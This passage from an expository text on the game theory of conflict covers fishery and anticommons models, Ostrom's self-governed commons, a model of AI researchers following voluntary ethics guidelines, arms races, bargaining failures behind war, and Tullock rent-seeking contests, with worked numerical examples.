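Acting separately, each country takes a larger share of the stock than it would if they fished as one owner, but ends up with about a fifth less fish. If they switched from fishing as one owner to acting separately, each country's catch would rise from 0.12 to 0.15 in the first season, then fall below 0.12 and stay there. Fish that a country leaves in the sea will breed, but the other country will catch some of the offspring. When a country takes those fish instead, it ignores the other's future loss.

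In Levhari and Mirman's equilibrium, each country reacts only to the size of the stock, so neither can punish the other for overfishing. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the countries respond to each other's past behaviour and worked out conditions under which the result could be efficient.

### When several owners can each block use

A resource can also go to waste when too many people have the right to keep others out. The legal scholar Michael Heller called this an anticommons in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), a study of Russia's move to a market economy. In his best-known example, Moscow shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside, because several parties each had the right to block a shop's use. Buchanan and Yoon presented a formal model of the problem in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000), in which too many rights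 to exclude cause underuse, just as too many rights to use cause overuse.

Suppose a trader needs a permit from each of two officials to use a shop for a day. The permits cost nothing to issue, and each official sets his own fee and keeps the money. The number of days traders buy is 12 minus the sum of the two fees. If each official charges 3, traders buy 6 days and each official earns 18. If one official then raises his fee to 4, traders buy 5 days, and he earns 20 while the other's income falls to 15.

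The payoffs are the same as in the lake example because the algebra is the same, with fees in place of effort. An official who raises his fee ignores the income the other official loses when fewer traders come. In equilibrium, each official charges 4. The last column of the table shows the traders' surplus, which is what the days are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Officials with a veto | Fee of each | Total fee | Days sold | Officials' total income | Traders' surplus |
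|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 0.5 |

A second veto leaves the traders 10 worse off and lowers the officials' combined income by 4, so the added power over others harms the officials as a group as well as the traders.

It is still hard to undo. An official who gave up his veto without payment would lose his 16, so someone has to buy him out. If a buyer collected ten of eleven officials' vetoes, the remaining official could earn 16 instead of 1, so each official would like to be the last to sell.

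A similar loss, which economists call double marginalisation, occurs along a supply chain. Suppose a manufacturer with no costs sets a price, and a shop adds a margin before selling to customers. The number of units customers buy is 12 minus the final price. The manufacturer charges 6, the shop charges 9 and customers buy 3 units. The two firms earn 18 and 9, for a total of 27. A merged firm would charge customers 6 per unit, a third less, and earn 36.

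A single holder is better than two in these examples, but it is not the best arrangement for everyone together. One official and the traders get a total of 54 (36 + 18). If permits were free, traders would use the shop for 12 days and get 72. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) makes a similar objection about knowledge. It calls single ownership a misleading remedy and Buchanan and Yoon's model incorrect even on its own economic assumptions. It adds that an anticommons in physical things is not always harmful. For example, a veto over fishing might save a lake from overfishing. The case for a single owner is therefore strongest when use does damage and weakest for things like knowledge, which one person can use without taking anything from anyone else.

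### Commons that govern themselves

Hardin's herders never talk, make rules or watch one another, and no one can keep newcomers out. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, studied communities that set and enforce rules for their commons. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Among the commons she studied, those that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, users who monitored one another, and penalties that started small and grew for repeat offenders.

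In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used laboratory experiments to challenge the view that people who are tempted to break a promise will keep it only if an outside authority enforces it. The players shared a commons, which the researchers called a common-pool resource. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. In others, players could not talk but could repeatedly penalise one another. A third set of groups talked once and could then impose penalties. The researchers concluded that self-governance is possible.

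The lake example suggests why users might need both talk and penalties. Two fishers can talk and agree on 3 units of effort each, but one who expects the other to keep the agreement could earn 2.25 more by putting in 4.5. A fine of more than 2.25 would remove the temptation if it were certain to be imposed. If eleven fishers agreed to divide the efficient effort equally, a cheater could gain up to 7.4, so the fine would have to be more than three times as large, and there would be more people to watch. People who can impose fines may also misuse them, as the students who punished generous contributors did in Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's experiments.

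Hardin later narrowed his claim. In Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that ruin is inevitable for an "unmanaged" commons and accepted that limits on each herder's animals had protected some old English pastures. He thought group size was decisive. Hutterite colonies, religious communities in North America that hold goods in common, could rely on shame to make members do their part until they approached about 150 people. He also described satellite photographs from 1974 of a fenced private ranch in northern Africa that had plenty of grass, while the open land around it was devastated. The photographs support his warning about unmanaged land, but they don't compare private ownership with shared management.

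Hardin and Ostrom agreed more than their reputations suggest. Even in 1968 Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, and Törbel's rule fits this well. They differed over how often users can set up and enforce such rules themselves. Ostrom's cases refute the claim that users of a commons are bound to ruin it. But they can't show how often users succeed, because commons that collapsed early are less likely to leave records.

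### The "AI commons"

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) borrows Hardin's phrase for a model of when AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines. It cites a survey that found 84 documents setting out principles for AI, 88% of them released since 2016. The guidelines it considers are not legally binding, and following them takes time and money.

Their model has a population of 100 researchers, who interact in groups of up to 20. Everyone starts with an endowment of 1. Those who follow the guidelines give up an amount c, and those who ignore them give up nothing. If enough members of a group follow the guidelines, the effort succeeds and nobody loses anything more. If too few do, then with probability r every member of the group loses a fraction m of their endowment. Both r and m represent researchers' beliefs about the danger, which may be wrong.

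The researchers in the model imitate each other rather than calculate a best response. One of them compares payoffs with another chosen at random and may copy that person's behaviour. The chance of copying rises with how much better the other is doing. At the settings LaCroix and Mohseni used, it is 50% if the two earn the same and about 62% if the other earns 0.1 more. Researchers also sometimes change their behaviour at random.

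Suppose following the guidelines lowers a researcher's payoff by 0.1, the expected loss from failure (r × m) is 0.5, and a group succeeds only if at least half its members follow the guidelines. Within any group, those who ignore the guidelines end up 0.1 ahead of those who follow them. A researcher gains by following them only when that researcher's choice decides whether the group succeeds. The table shows how often that happens if half of all researchers follow the guidelines.

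| Group size | Followers needed | Chance that one person's choice is decisive | Expected gain from following | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 17.6% | 0.09 | 0.1 |

A researcher gains by following the guidelines in the small group but not in the large one. LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations showed broadly the same pattern. Researchers were more likely to follow the guidelines when doing so took little sacrifice, groups were small, they thought failure likely and serious, and success required a smaller share of the group to follow them. In many cases, the population could end up with either nobody or only some researchers following the guidelines. It was rare for nearly everyone to follow them.

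They concluded that guidelines should be voluntary, easy to comply with and aimed at small groups such as single laboratories, and that combining many demands in one document may cause them all to fail. They also suggested that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, but this is risky because researchers who discovered the exaggeration might trust the next warning less.

The advice about small groups relies on the model's assumption that a group that fails harms only its own members, which may not hold for the most serious risks. If one laboratory's failure could harm everyone, the relevant group is the whole population, however many small agreements its members sign. LaCroix and Mohseni present their results as tentative hypotheses for others to test against evidence, and the model contains no data on how AI researchers behave.

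Despite its title, the paper models a public good that appears only once enough people contribute, not a commons. No researcher uses up anything that others need, and when a group avoids a loss, one member's safety doesn't reduce another's. Quotas and single ownership, the usual remedies for an overfished lake, don't apply because there is no limited resource to divide or protect. Making it easier to contribute and giving people confidence that enough others will take part are more likely to help. A model of a real AI commons would need something that each developer's actions could deplete, such as public trust in the industry.

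## Arms races and the failure to strike a bargain

Two states that arm against each other can both spend heavily and end up no safer. Each state's new weapons make the other feel less safe, and the state buying them has little reason to take that into account. If the rivalry ends in war, both lose more, although they could have avoided the war by dividing whatever they were fighting over.

### Richardson's equations

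Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. In his model, x and y are the arms of two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those arms grow or shrink:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure the burden of its own arms, and g and h stand for lasting grievances.

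Suppose both countries have a reaction of 1, a burden of 2 and a grievance of 3. Their arms, x and y, stop changing when y − 2x + 3 = 0 and x − 2y + 3 = 0, which gives 3 each. If both have more than 3, the burden makes them cut back, and if both have less, they build. If a treaty scrapped all their weapons, arms would climb back to 3 unless the reactions, burdens or grievances changed. If one country gave up its grievance, it would settle at 1 and its rival at 2.

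Now suppose the reaction is 2 and the burden is 1. If both countries start with no arms, each has about 5 after one unit of time, 19 after two and 57 after three, and the growth never stops. In general, arms level off if a × b is greater than k × l and grow without limit if a × b is smaller.

A third country can destabilize an arms race that would level off between two. With a reaction of 1, a burden of 1.5 and a grievance of 3, two countries each settle at an arms level of 6. If a third country with the same values joins them, each country reacts to two rivals. Its total reaction of 2 then exceeds its burden of 1.5, so all three arm without limit.

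The countries in Richardson's arms race model don't choose strategically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, quotes Richardson's remark that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations also include no payoffs and no decision to attack, so they can't show whether an arms race leaves anyone worse off or why it might end in war.

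### The security dilemma

Even states that stop to think may arm. Because no authority can enforce promises between states, what one state does to make itself safer tends to make others less safe, a problem Jervis (1978) examined in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. A government may buy tanks only to guard its border, but its neighbour can't be sure that the tanks will stay there.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the balance between offence and defence. Suppose a defender needs only 50 units of force to hold off an attacker with 100. Two states with 100 each are then both safe. If attacking is easier and the defender needs 200, two equal states can't both be safe. If one builds up to 200, its rival will want 400. These cases resemble Richardson's model with reactions of 0.5 and 2.

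The other variable is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If they can, a state that wants only safety can buy arms that don't threaten anyone, and other states can recognise an aggressor by what it buys. The two variables produce four situations.

| | Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Offensive and defensive arms look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking is easier** | States that want only safety still threaten each other | A state can show that it is peaceful, but defending itself is expensive |
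| **Defending is easier** | States may alarm each other, but both can be safe | States can be safe without alarming each other |

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, see little practical difference between offensive and defensive weapons. They also point to a gap in Jervis's theory. Jervis treated the security dilemma partly as a stag hunt, in which each state prefers that nobody arms but wants to arm if the other will. If both states know these payoffs, it isn't clear why they would fail to choose the outcome they both prefer. Jervis argued that leaders don't fully understand the spiral they are in. Baliga and Sjöström showed that an arms race can start even between leaders who understand it perfectly.

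### How a few aggressors can start a race

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, c, but not the other's. This cost includes political and moral costs as well as money. The table gives one government's payoffs, with illustrative numbers.

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not build** | 0 | −10 |
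| **Builds** | 0.4 − c | −c |

Suppose a government's cost of building arms, c, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. A government with a cost below 0.4 builds arms no matter what its rival does. These committed aggressors make up only 5% of governments. The other 95% would rather stay unarmed if they could be sure that their rival would too.

A government that thinks its rival will build with probability p gains by building if its cost is below 0.4 × (1 − p) + 10p. When p is 5%, this threshold is 0.88, so governments with costs between 0.4 and 0.88 also build, out of fear of the aggressors, and the share of builders rises to 11%. Governments that anticipate this face an 11% risk, so more of them build. The share keeps rising, to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%.

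In the only equilibrium, every government builds a new weapon and gets −c instead of the 0 it would get if neither built. Even aggressors end up worse off, because they gain from the weapon only when the rival has none. In 90% of pairs, neither government is an aggressor, and neither would have built if each had known this about the other.

Every government ends up arming if a "multiplier condition" holds: for every cost c, the share of governments with a cost below c, multiplied by the loss from being the only one unarmed, is at least c. In the example, the share is c/8 and the loss is 10, so the product is 10c/8, which is always at least c.

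The condition fails if few governments have low costs. Suppose 5% are still aggressors but everyone else has a cost between 6 and 8. A 5% risk justifies building only at a cost below 0.88, so that risk alone doesn't lead the others to build. Universal building is still an equilibrium, but so is restraint by everyone except the aggressors. Baliga and Sjöström note that the unravelling also can't happen if everybody knows one government's preferences.

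### When talk can stop the race

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which governments can prevent many arms races by exchanging messages that are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs. Each government announces that it is a Hawk or a Dove before deciding whether to build. This works even though every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful, whatever it plans to do. When applied to the example, Baliga and Sjöström's conditions divide governments into three groups.

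| Group | Cost of building | Share of governments | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 1.52 | 19% | Dove |
| Fairly tough | 1.52 to 2.87 | 17% | Hawk |
| Normal | above 2.87 | 64% | Dove |

If both governments say Hawk, neither builds weapons. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build. If both say Dove, normal governments stay unarmed and very tough ones build.

No government gains by sending a different message. The very tough say Dove because they want to arm against a rival that doesn't. Normal governments say Dove because saying Hawk would draw them into more races. Fairly tough governments care most about matching what the rival does, and they learn exactly what to expect by saying Hawk. Their absence from the group that says Dove leaves a gap in costs between its very tough and normal members, which stops the fear from spreading.

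Both governments always build without talk, but with it, neither builds in 44% of pairs, both build in 32%, and only one builds in 24%. Talk works better when there are fewer aggressors. If the gain from having the only new weapon were so small that only one government in 300 was an aggressor, neither would build in about 77% of pairs. Baliga and Sjöström proved that the chance of a race approaches zero as aggressors become rarer. But there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, and talk can't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side is known to prefer arming no matter what the other does.

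Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of all these strategies. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of Britain's but did not intend to keep the agreement, like the very tough government that says Dove. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere Doves when they signed the 1963 test ban treaty.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) presents a later model in which one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and makes it back down otherwise. A government that arms to deter a rival therefore needs to know which situation it is in.

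### Why rivals don't settle

Arms cost money, and war also kills people and destroys property. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states that know this don't agree on a settlement beforehand. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. Any split that gives each state strictly between 40 and 60 is therefore better for both than war.

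If state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and war would cost them c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon called this the bargaining range. It exists even if one state is much stronger. If war would cost each state 10% of the prize, a state with a 90% chance of winning would accept any share above 80%, and its rival would concede any share below 100%.

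This challenges Oye's advice to check a conflict for deadlock, in which the parties prefer mutual defection. Fearon argued that scholars wrongly assume rational states can face a choice in which no agreement is better for both than war. His result requires that the prize can be divided and that neither state enjoys gambling. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that neither assumption is necessary. If the states can't divide the prize, they could toss a coin for it, which would be worth 50 to each instead of 40, but the loser might refuse to hand it over.

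*Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) connects the puzzle to the Coase theorem, which suggests that rational parties who negotiate freely will reach the outcome with the largest total value. The theorem holds only if, among other conditions, the parties can pay each other without restriction and nobody has private information.

Private information can keep states from recognizing the splits that both would prefer to war. In the example, if each state thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from war after costs, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. Rational states could correct this by sharing what they know, but wanting a good deal gives them a reason to exaggerate their strength or hide their plans.

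Uncertainty about a rival's costs can have the same effect. Suppose state A makes a final demand, believing that war is equally likely to cost state B 10 or 40. A can safely demand 60. If it demands 90, B gives in when its cost is 40 but fights when its cost is 10. A then gets 90 half the time and 40 from war the other half, for an average of 65, so it does better by accepting a 50% risk of war. B could say that its cost is only 10, but A would have no reason to believe it, because B would say so in either case.

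Fearon's example of such a failure is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Announcing this would not have worked, because the Russians would not have believed it, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

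Bargaining can also fail when neither side has any secrets. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, war costs each of them 10, and the state that strikes first wins 65% of the time. Striking first is then worth 55, and waiting to be attacked is worth 25. Both states would prefer an even split, worth 50 each, to a war with even odds, worth 40 each. But each would need at least 55 to refrain from striking first, and the prize is too small to give both that much. The result is a prisoner's dilemma. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 55%, any split that gave each state between 45 and 55 would hold.

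Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage is often large enough to cause war by itself. European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thought it more likely that such beliefs narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

### When power is about to shift

A first-strike advantage creates a commitment problem, in which a deal that would help all parties fails because one party would later gain by breaking it and nobody can force that party to keep its promise. The same problem can cause a preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger.

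Suppose a prize yields 100 in each of two periods. A war costs each side 10 and gives the winner the prize for all remaining periods. The declining state has a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance in the next period. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 to it.

To keep the peace, the rising state can give up the whole 100 in the first period. But in the second period it could get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to accept less. The declining state can therefore expect at most 20 in the second period, or 120 over both periods.

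| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 170 | 10 |
| Peace on the best terms the rising state can credibly offer | 120 | 80 |
| A deal that both prefer to war | 175 | 25 |

The declining state attacks, although both states would be better off with 175 and 25. The rising state would promise those terms to avoid a war now, but it would break the promise once it was strong. Fearon emphasised that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

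According to Powell, war follows if the shift in power in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total that peace would provide minus the sum of what each side could secure by fighting now. In the example, what the rising state could secure by fighting grows from 10 to 80, a shift of 70, while the surplus is 200 − 170 − 10 = 20. If the declining state's odds fell only to 60%, the shift would be exactly 20, and peace would be just possible.

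The rising state's future strength therefore harms it as well as its rival. If it could limit its chance of winning in the second period to just under 40%, it could keep the peace and get nearly 30 instead of 10. Fearon noted that a rising state may have a reason to give away some of the sources of its new power, and he interpreted the "compensation" that European states once gave each other as an example. The sacrifice has to be hard to reverse, because otherwise it is only another promise.

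Powell showed that shifts in power inside a country can cause war too. Suppose two states again dispute a prize of 100 with even odds, and war destroys a tenth of it. One state's ruling faction gets 80% of its state's share if it stays in power and 20% if it loses power. It has a 50% chance of losing power in peacetime, but winning a war would secure its position. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 90 = 36 to the faction. A peaceful settlement is worth only half of the state's share to the faction, so it would need its state to get at least 72, and the other state would concede at most 55. The faction therefore chooses war, although the country as a whole would do better with an even split. Both factions could gain from peace if the opposition could commit to sharing more generously after taking power.

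The cost of an arms race can become a reason to fight. Suppose two states each receive 50 a year for ten years and must each spend 10 a year on deterring the other, leaving each with 400. A war would cost each side 30 and give the winner all 100 a year, with no further need for weapons. With even odds of winning, each state can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 30 = 470 from war. Disarming together would give each 500, but neither could trust the other to stay disarmed. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Eisenhower did not attack, so the letter is evidence only that a leader considered the argument.

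### What real arms races show

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Their spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for his model, though he noted that some other conflicts had begun without an arms race. Smith points out that the same growth could occur if each country's arms industry pushed spending up without either country reacting to the other, or if both countries were responding to a third.

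Later statistical work has given the equations little support. Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of a stable relationship between two countries' military spending or capability. The evidence looked stronger for India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both acquired nuclear weapons. The results also depend heavily on how researchers measure arms and which other factors they include, and they can keep adjusting these choices until the model appears to fit. Such tests therefore can't fully refute the model, but they give no good reason to use it for prediction.

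The game-theoretic models have faced fewer tests. Smith observes that papers in this tradition usually illustrate the mathematics with historical examples rather than test it. Baliga and Sjöström's cases, for example, show that governments have used each negotiating strategy, but not that fear spread from a few aggressors to everyone else.

Powell used evidence about how wars begin and how long they last to compare private information and commitment problems as explanations for war. If private information were the only cause, wars should end once the fighting had revealed each side's strength. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood each other well. Britain also became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. These cases suggest that private information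 isn't the whole explanation, but they don't prove that shifting power was the cause. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. This is one historian's judgement of leaders' motives, and leaders have a reason to describe an attack as a precaution.

Even a reliable link between arms races and war would not show that the states were wrong to arm. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), argues that Jervis's theory shows how the spiral can be rational, because states that seek only security can still have good reasons to compete. He adds that although states always lack a higher authority, competition is more attractive in some conditions than in others. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, for example, a government that is certain its rival will build loses at most 8 if it builds and 10 if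 it does not. Arming is then its best choice, and a critic who blames it for the race has to explain how it could have made the rival stop.

Arms may also prevent some wars by making war more destructive. If war did 30 units of damage to each state instead of 10 in Fearon's example, the range of acceptable splits would widen from 40–60 to 20–80. Hostility can lead states both to arm and to fight, so arms races and wars may occur together even when the weapons made war less likely. To measure the weapons' effect, researchers would need to compare equally hostile rivals with different levels of arms, but they can observe hostility only indirectly.

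## Contests in which rivals spend the prize on winning it

The states in Fearon's model know their chances of winning a war and cannot change them. Rivals can often improve their chances by spending more on weapons, lawyers or lobbyists. A contest is a game in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize and do not get back what they spend.

### Tullock's contest

The economist Gordon Tullock set out the standard model in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). It works like a lottery in which each unit of spending buys one ticket. If one rival spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y). For a prize of 100, the first rival's expected payoff is

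100 × x/(x + y) − x

One more unit of spending raises that rival's expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)². The rival gains by spending more until this increase falls to 1, the cost of the unit. When both rivals do this, they spend 25 each. Each has an even chance of winning 100, and so expects a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. If they had split the prize evenly and spent nothing, each would have had 50.

Rivals are tempted to break an agreement to spend less. If both keep a promise to spend only 1, each has an expected gain of 49. If one secretly spends 9 instead, that rival has a 90% chance of winning and an expected gain of 81, while the other's expected gain falls to 9.

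With n rivals, each spends 100(n − 1)/n² and expects 100/n².

| Rivals | Spending of each | Total spending | Expected payoff of each | Payoff of each from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

The price of anarchy is equal to the number of rivals, because the best total is 100 and the equilibrium total is 100/n.

Everyone is worse off only if one judges the contest before its result, because afterwards the winner of the two-player contest has 75 and the loser has −25. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) point out in *Economics of Conflict* that the incentives are the same if the rivals instead divide the prize in proportion to their spending, in which case each ends up with 25 for certain.

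A rival with an advantage may also prefer the contest to an even split. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and one rival's spending counts three times as much as the other's. In equilibrium each spends 18.75, and the favoured rival wins three times out of four. After subtracting spending, the favoured rival expects to gain 56.25 and the other 6.25. The favoured rival would therefore refuse an even split, which gives it only 50, but both would do better by dividing the prize 75 to 25 without a contest.

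### The cost of seeking rents

Tullock had described the underlying problem in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967). A theft only moves wealth from one person to another, but thieves spend time and money on stealing and owners spend money on locks. Tariffs and monopolies have a similar hidden cost if firms spend resources to obtain or resist them. Anne Krueger named this activity rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which examined competition for import licences. A rent here is income from a privilege, such as a licence that keeps competitors out.

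Richard Posner extended the argument in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1975). *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* attributes to him the claim that rent-seekers together spend the full value of the prize, and notes that the claim depends on free entry, which removes all profit as it does in Gordon's fishery. In Tullock's contest, a small entry fee is enough to keep newcomers out. With a fee of 1, a tenth rival would only break even.

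Economists call the loss of the prize through spending "dissipation". Early estimates often assumed that dissipation was complete, because researchers could estimate the value of a privilege more easily than the spending on it. With two rivals in Tullock's contest, this assumption would make the estimated loss twice the true loss.

### Decisive contests

The loss also depends on how strongly a difference in spending affects the result. Tullock's model allows for this with an exponent m, which makes the first rival's chance of winning

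xᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ)

The exponent m measures the contest's decisiveness. A rival who spends twice as much as the other has a 67% chance of winning if m is 1, and an 80% chance if m is 2. In equilibrium, two rivals competing for a prize worth 100 spend 25m each. When m is 2, each spends 50, so their combined spending equals the prize and each has an expected gain of zero.

For higher values of m, the same formula gives a total larger than the prize. If m were 3, each rival would spend 75 and expect to lose 25. This isn't an equilibrium, although Tullock took the possibility seriously, because either rival could avoid the loss by spending nothing. Rivals who calculate correctly will randomise instead. For example, if the higher spender always wins, each rival picks an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Together they spend 100 on average, and more than 100 half the time.

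### The paradox of power

In many conflicts, the rivals have to produce the prize themselves. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that the poorer side in such conflicts often improves its position relative to the richer one, because it has reason to fight harder.

Suppose two sides have total resources of 200, which they divide between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool. If they fight with F₁ and F₂, and decisiveness is 1, the first side's expected payoff is

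F₁/(F₁ + F₂) × (200 − F₁ − F₂)

A side that puts more into fighting gets a larger share of a smaller total output. If each side starts with 100 units of resources, in equilibrium each puts 50 into fighting, total output falls from 200 to 100, and each side gets 50. The outcome is the same if one side starts with 150 and the other with 50. The poorer side then puts all its resources into fighting and produces nothing, while the richer side puts in a third of its resources.

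To see why the poorer side fights relatively harder, suppose each side starts by using a fifth of its resources for fighting, which is 30 for the richer side and 10 for the poorer. The pool is 160, of which the richer side gets 120 and the poorer 40. Moving one more unit into fighting would raise the poorer side's payoff by about 2.7, but the richer side's by only about 0.2. The richer side gains less because it already has three quarters of the pool, so it has less left to win and bears three quarters of the loss when production falls.

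The harm from this struggle can be very uneven. If property were secure, each side could put all its resources into production and keep the output. Compared with that, two sides that start with 100 each lose 50 each by fighting. If they start with 150 and 50, the richer side loses 100 and the poorer side loses nothing.

Greater decisiveness changes the result because the poorer side runs out of resources. The table shows the equilibrium when the two sides begin with 150 and 50.

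| Decisiveness | Richer side fights with | Poorer side fights with | Output | Richer side gets | Poorer side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 33 | 133 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 64 | 50 | 86 | 53 | 32 |
| 4 | 69 | 50 | 81 | 63 | 17 |

At a decisiveness of 2, two sides with 100 each would both put 67 into fighting, but the poorer side here has only 50 in total. The gap still narrows, because the richer side starts with three times as much as the poorer side and ends with 1.7 times as much. At a decisiveness of 4, the richer side ends with 3.7 times as much, so the paradox disappears. Even then, the richer side ends with less than half of the 150 it could have produced and kept under secure property.

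*Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* shows that two equally skilled nations competing for a fixed prize expect the same payoff, however unequal their wealth, unless the poorer one has less than a quarter of the prize to spend. If the poorer nation has only 9 to spend on a prize of 100, the richer one spends 21. The richer nation then expects to gain 49 after subtracting its spending, and the poorer one 21. If a rule limited both nations to spending 9, each would expect a net gain of 41.

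When two sides differ in productivity, the less productive one can gain from fighting. Suppose each has 100 units of resources, but one produces 4 units of output from each unit and the other produces 1. At a decisiveness of 1, the more productive side puts 42 units into fighting. The less productive side puts in 83, because it gives up less output by fighting. It can then expect 167 units of output, and the more productive side can expect 83. Under secure property, the less productive side would have had 100 and the other 400. The less productive side would therefore give up fighting only for a deal worth at least 167. Total output without fighting would be 500, so both sides could gain from such a deal if they could enforce it.

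Hausken, in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, notes that a newcomer adds to the prize when rivals produce it, but is only another claimant when the prize is fixed. Even when rivals produce the prize, extra fighting can cancel the newcomer's contribution. At a decisiveness of 1, ten sides with 100 each would put 90 each into fighting, leaving a total output of 100, the same as with two sides.

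### Peace without enforcement

Peace can't last in Tullock's contest without enforcement, because a rival who spends a tiny amount is certain to beat one who spends nothing. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, showed that peace is possible in other contests, even if the sides meet only once. The sides can remain unarmed if a small amount of arms does little to raise the chance of winning and both sides are similarly productive.

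Suppose two equally productive sides each have 100 units to divide between production and arms, and the winner takes everything they produce. If neither arms, they produce 200 and each expects half. A side that moves one unit from production to arms loses 0.5, its half of the lost output, and gains 200 multiplied by the increase in its chance of winning. Both therefore stay unarmed only if the first unit of arms raises that chance by no more than 0.25 percentage points.

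If one side is four times as productive as the other, together they can produce 500. The more productive side now loses an expected 2 by moving a unit into arms, while the other still loses only 0.5. The less productive side will therefore arm if the first unit raises its chance of winning by more than 0.1 percentage points, while the more productive side needs an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points.

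Between these limits, one side may arm while the other keeps working. Suppose a side's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.006d)), where d is its lead in arms. The first unit of arms then raises that chance by 0.15 percentage points. The less productive side puts 74 into arms and expects 260 of the remaining output of 426. The more productive side expects 167, but would expect even less if it armed too. This illustrates Skaperdas's finding that cooperation is compatible with one side dominating the other.

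These conditions are hard to check. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote their review, they knew of no empirical estimates of how arms affect the chance of winning. Rivals might bargain instead of fighting, but their arms would still influence the terms.

### What people spend in experiments

Laboratory experiments suggest that real contests could be more wasteful than the theory predicts. Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment on Tullock's contest in 1989, in which pairs of people competed for $8. In equilibrium each person would have spent $2, but on average they spent significantly more.

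Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments with equally placed contestants. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, by 10% to 256%. The median excess was 72%. In a two-player contest for a prize of 100, each player would then spend 43 instead of 25, and each player's expected payoff would fall from 25 to 7.

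The excess tends to grow with the number of contestants. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, described by Sheremeta, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. The table applies these percentages to a prize of 100.

| Players | Total spending in equilibrium | Total spending with the observed excess | Average payoff with the observed excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 65 | 17.5 |
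| 4 | 75 | 121 | −5 |
| 9 | 89 | 293 | −21 |

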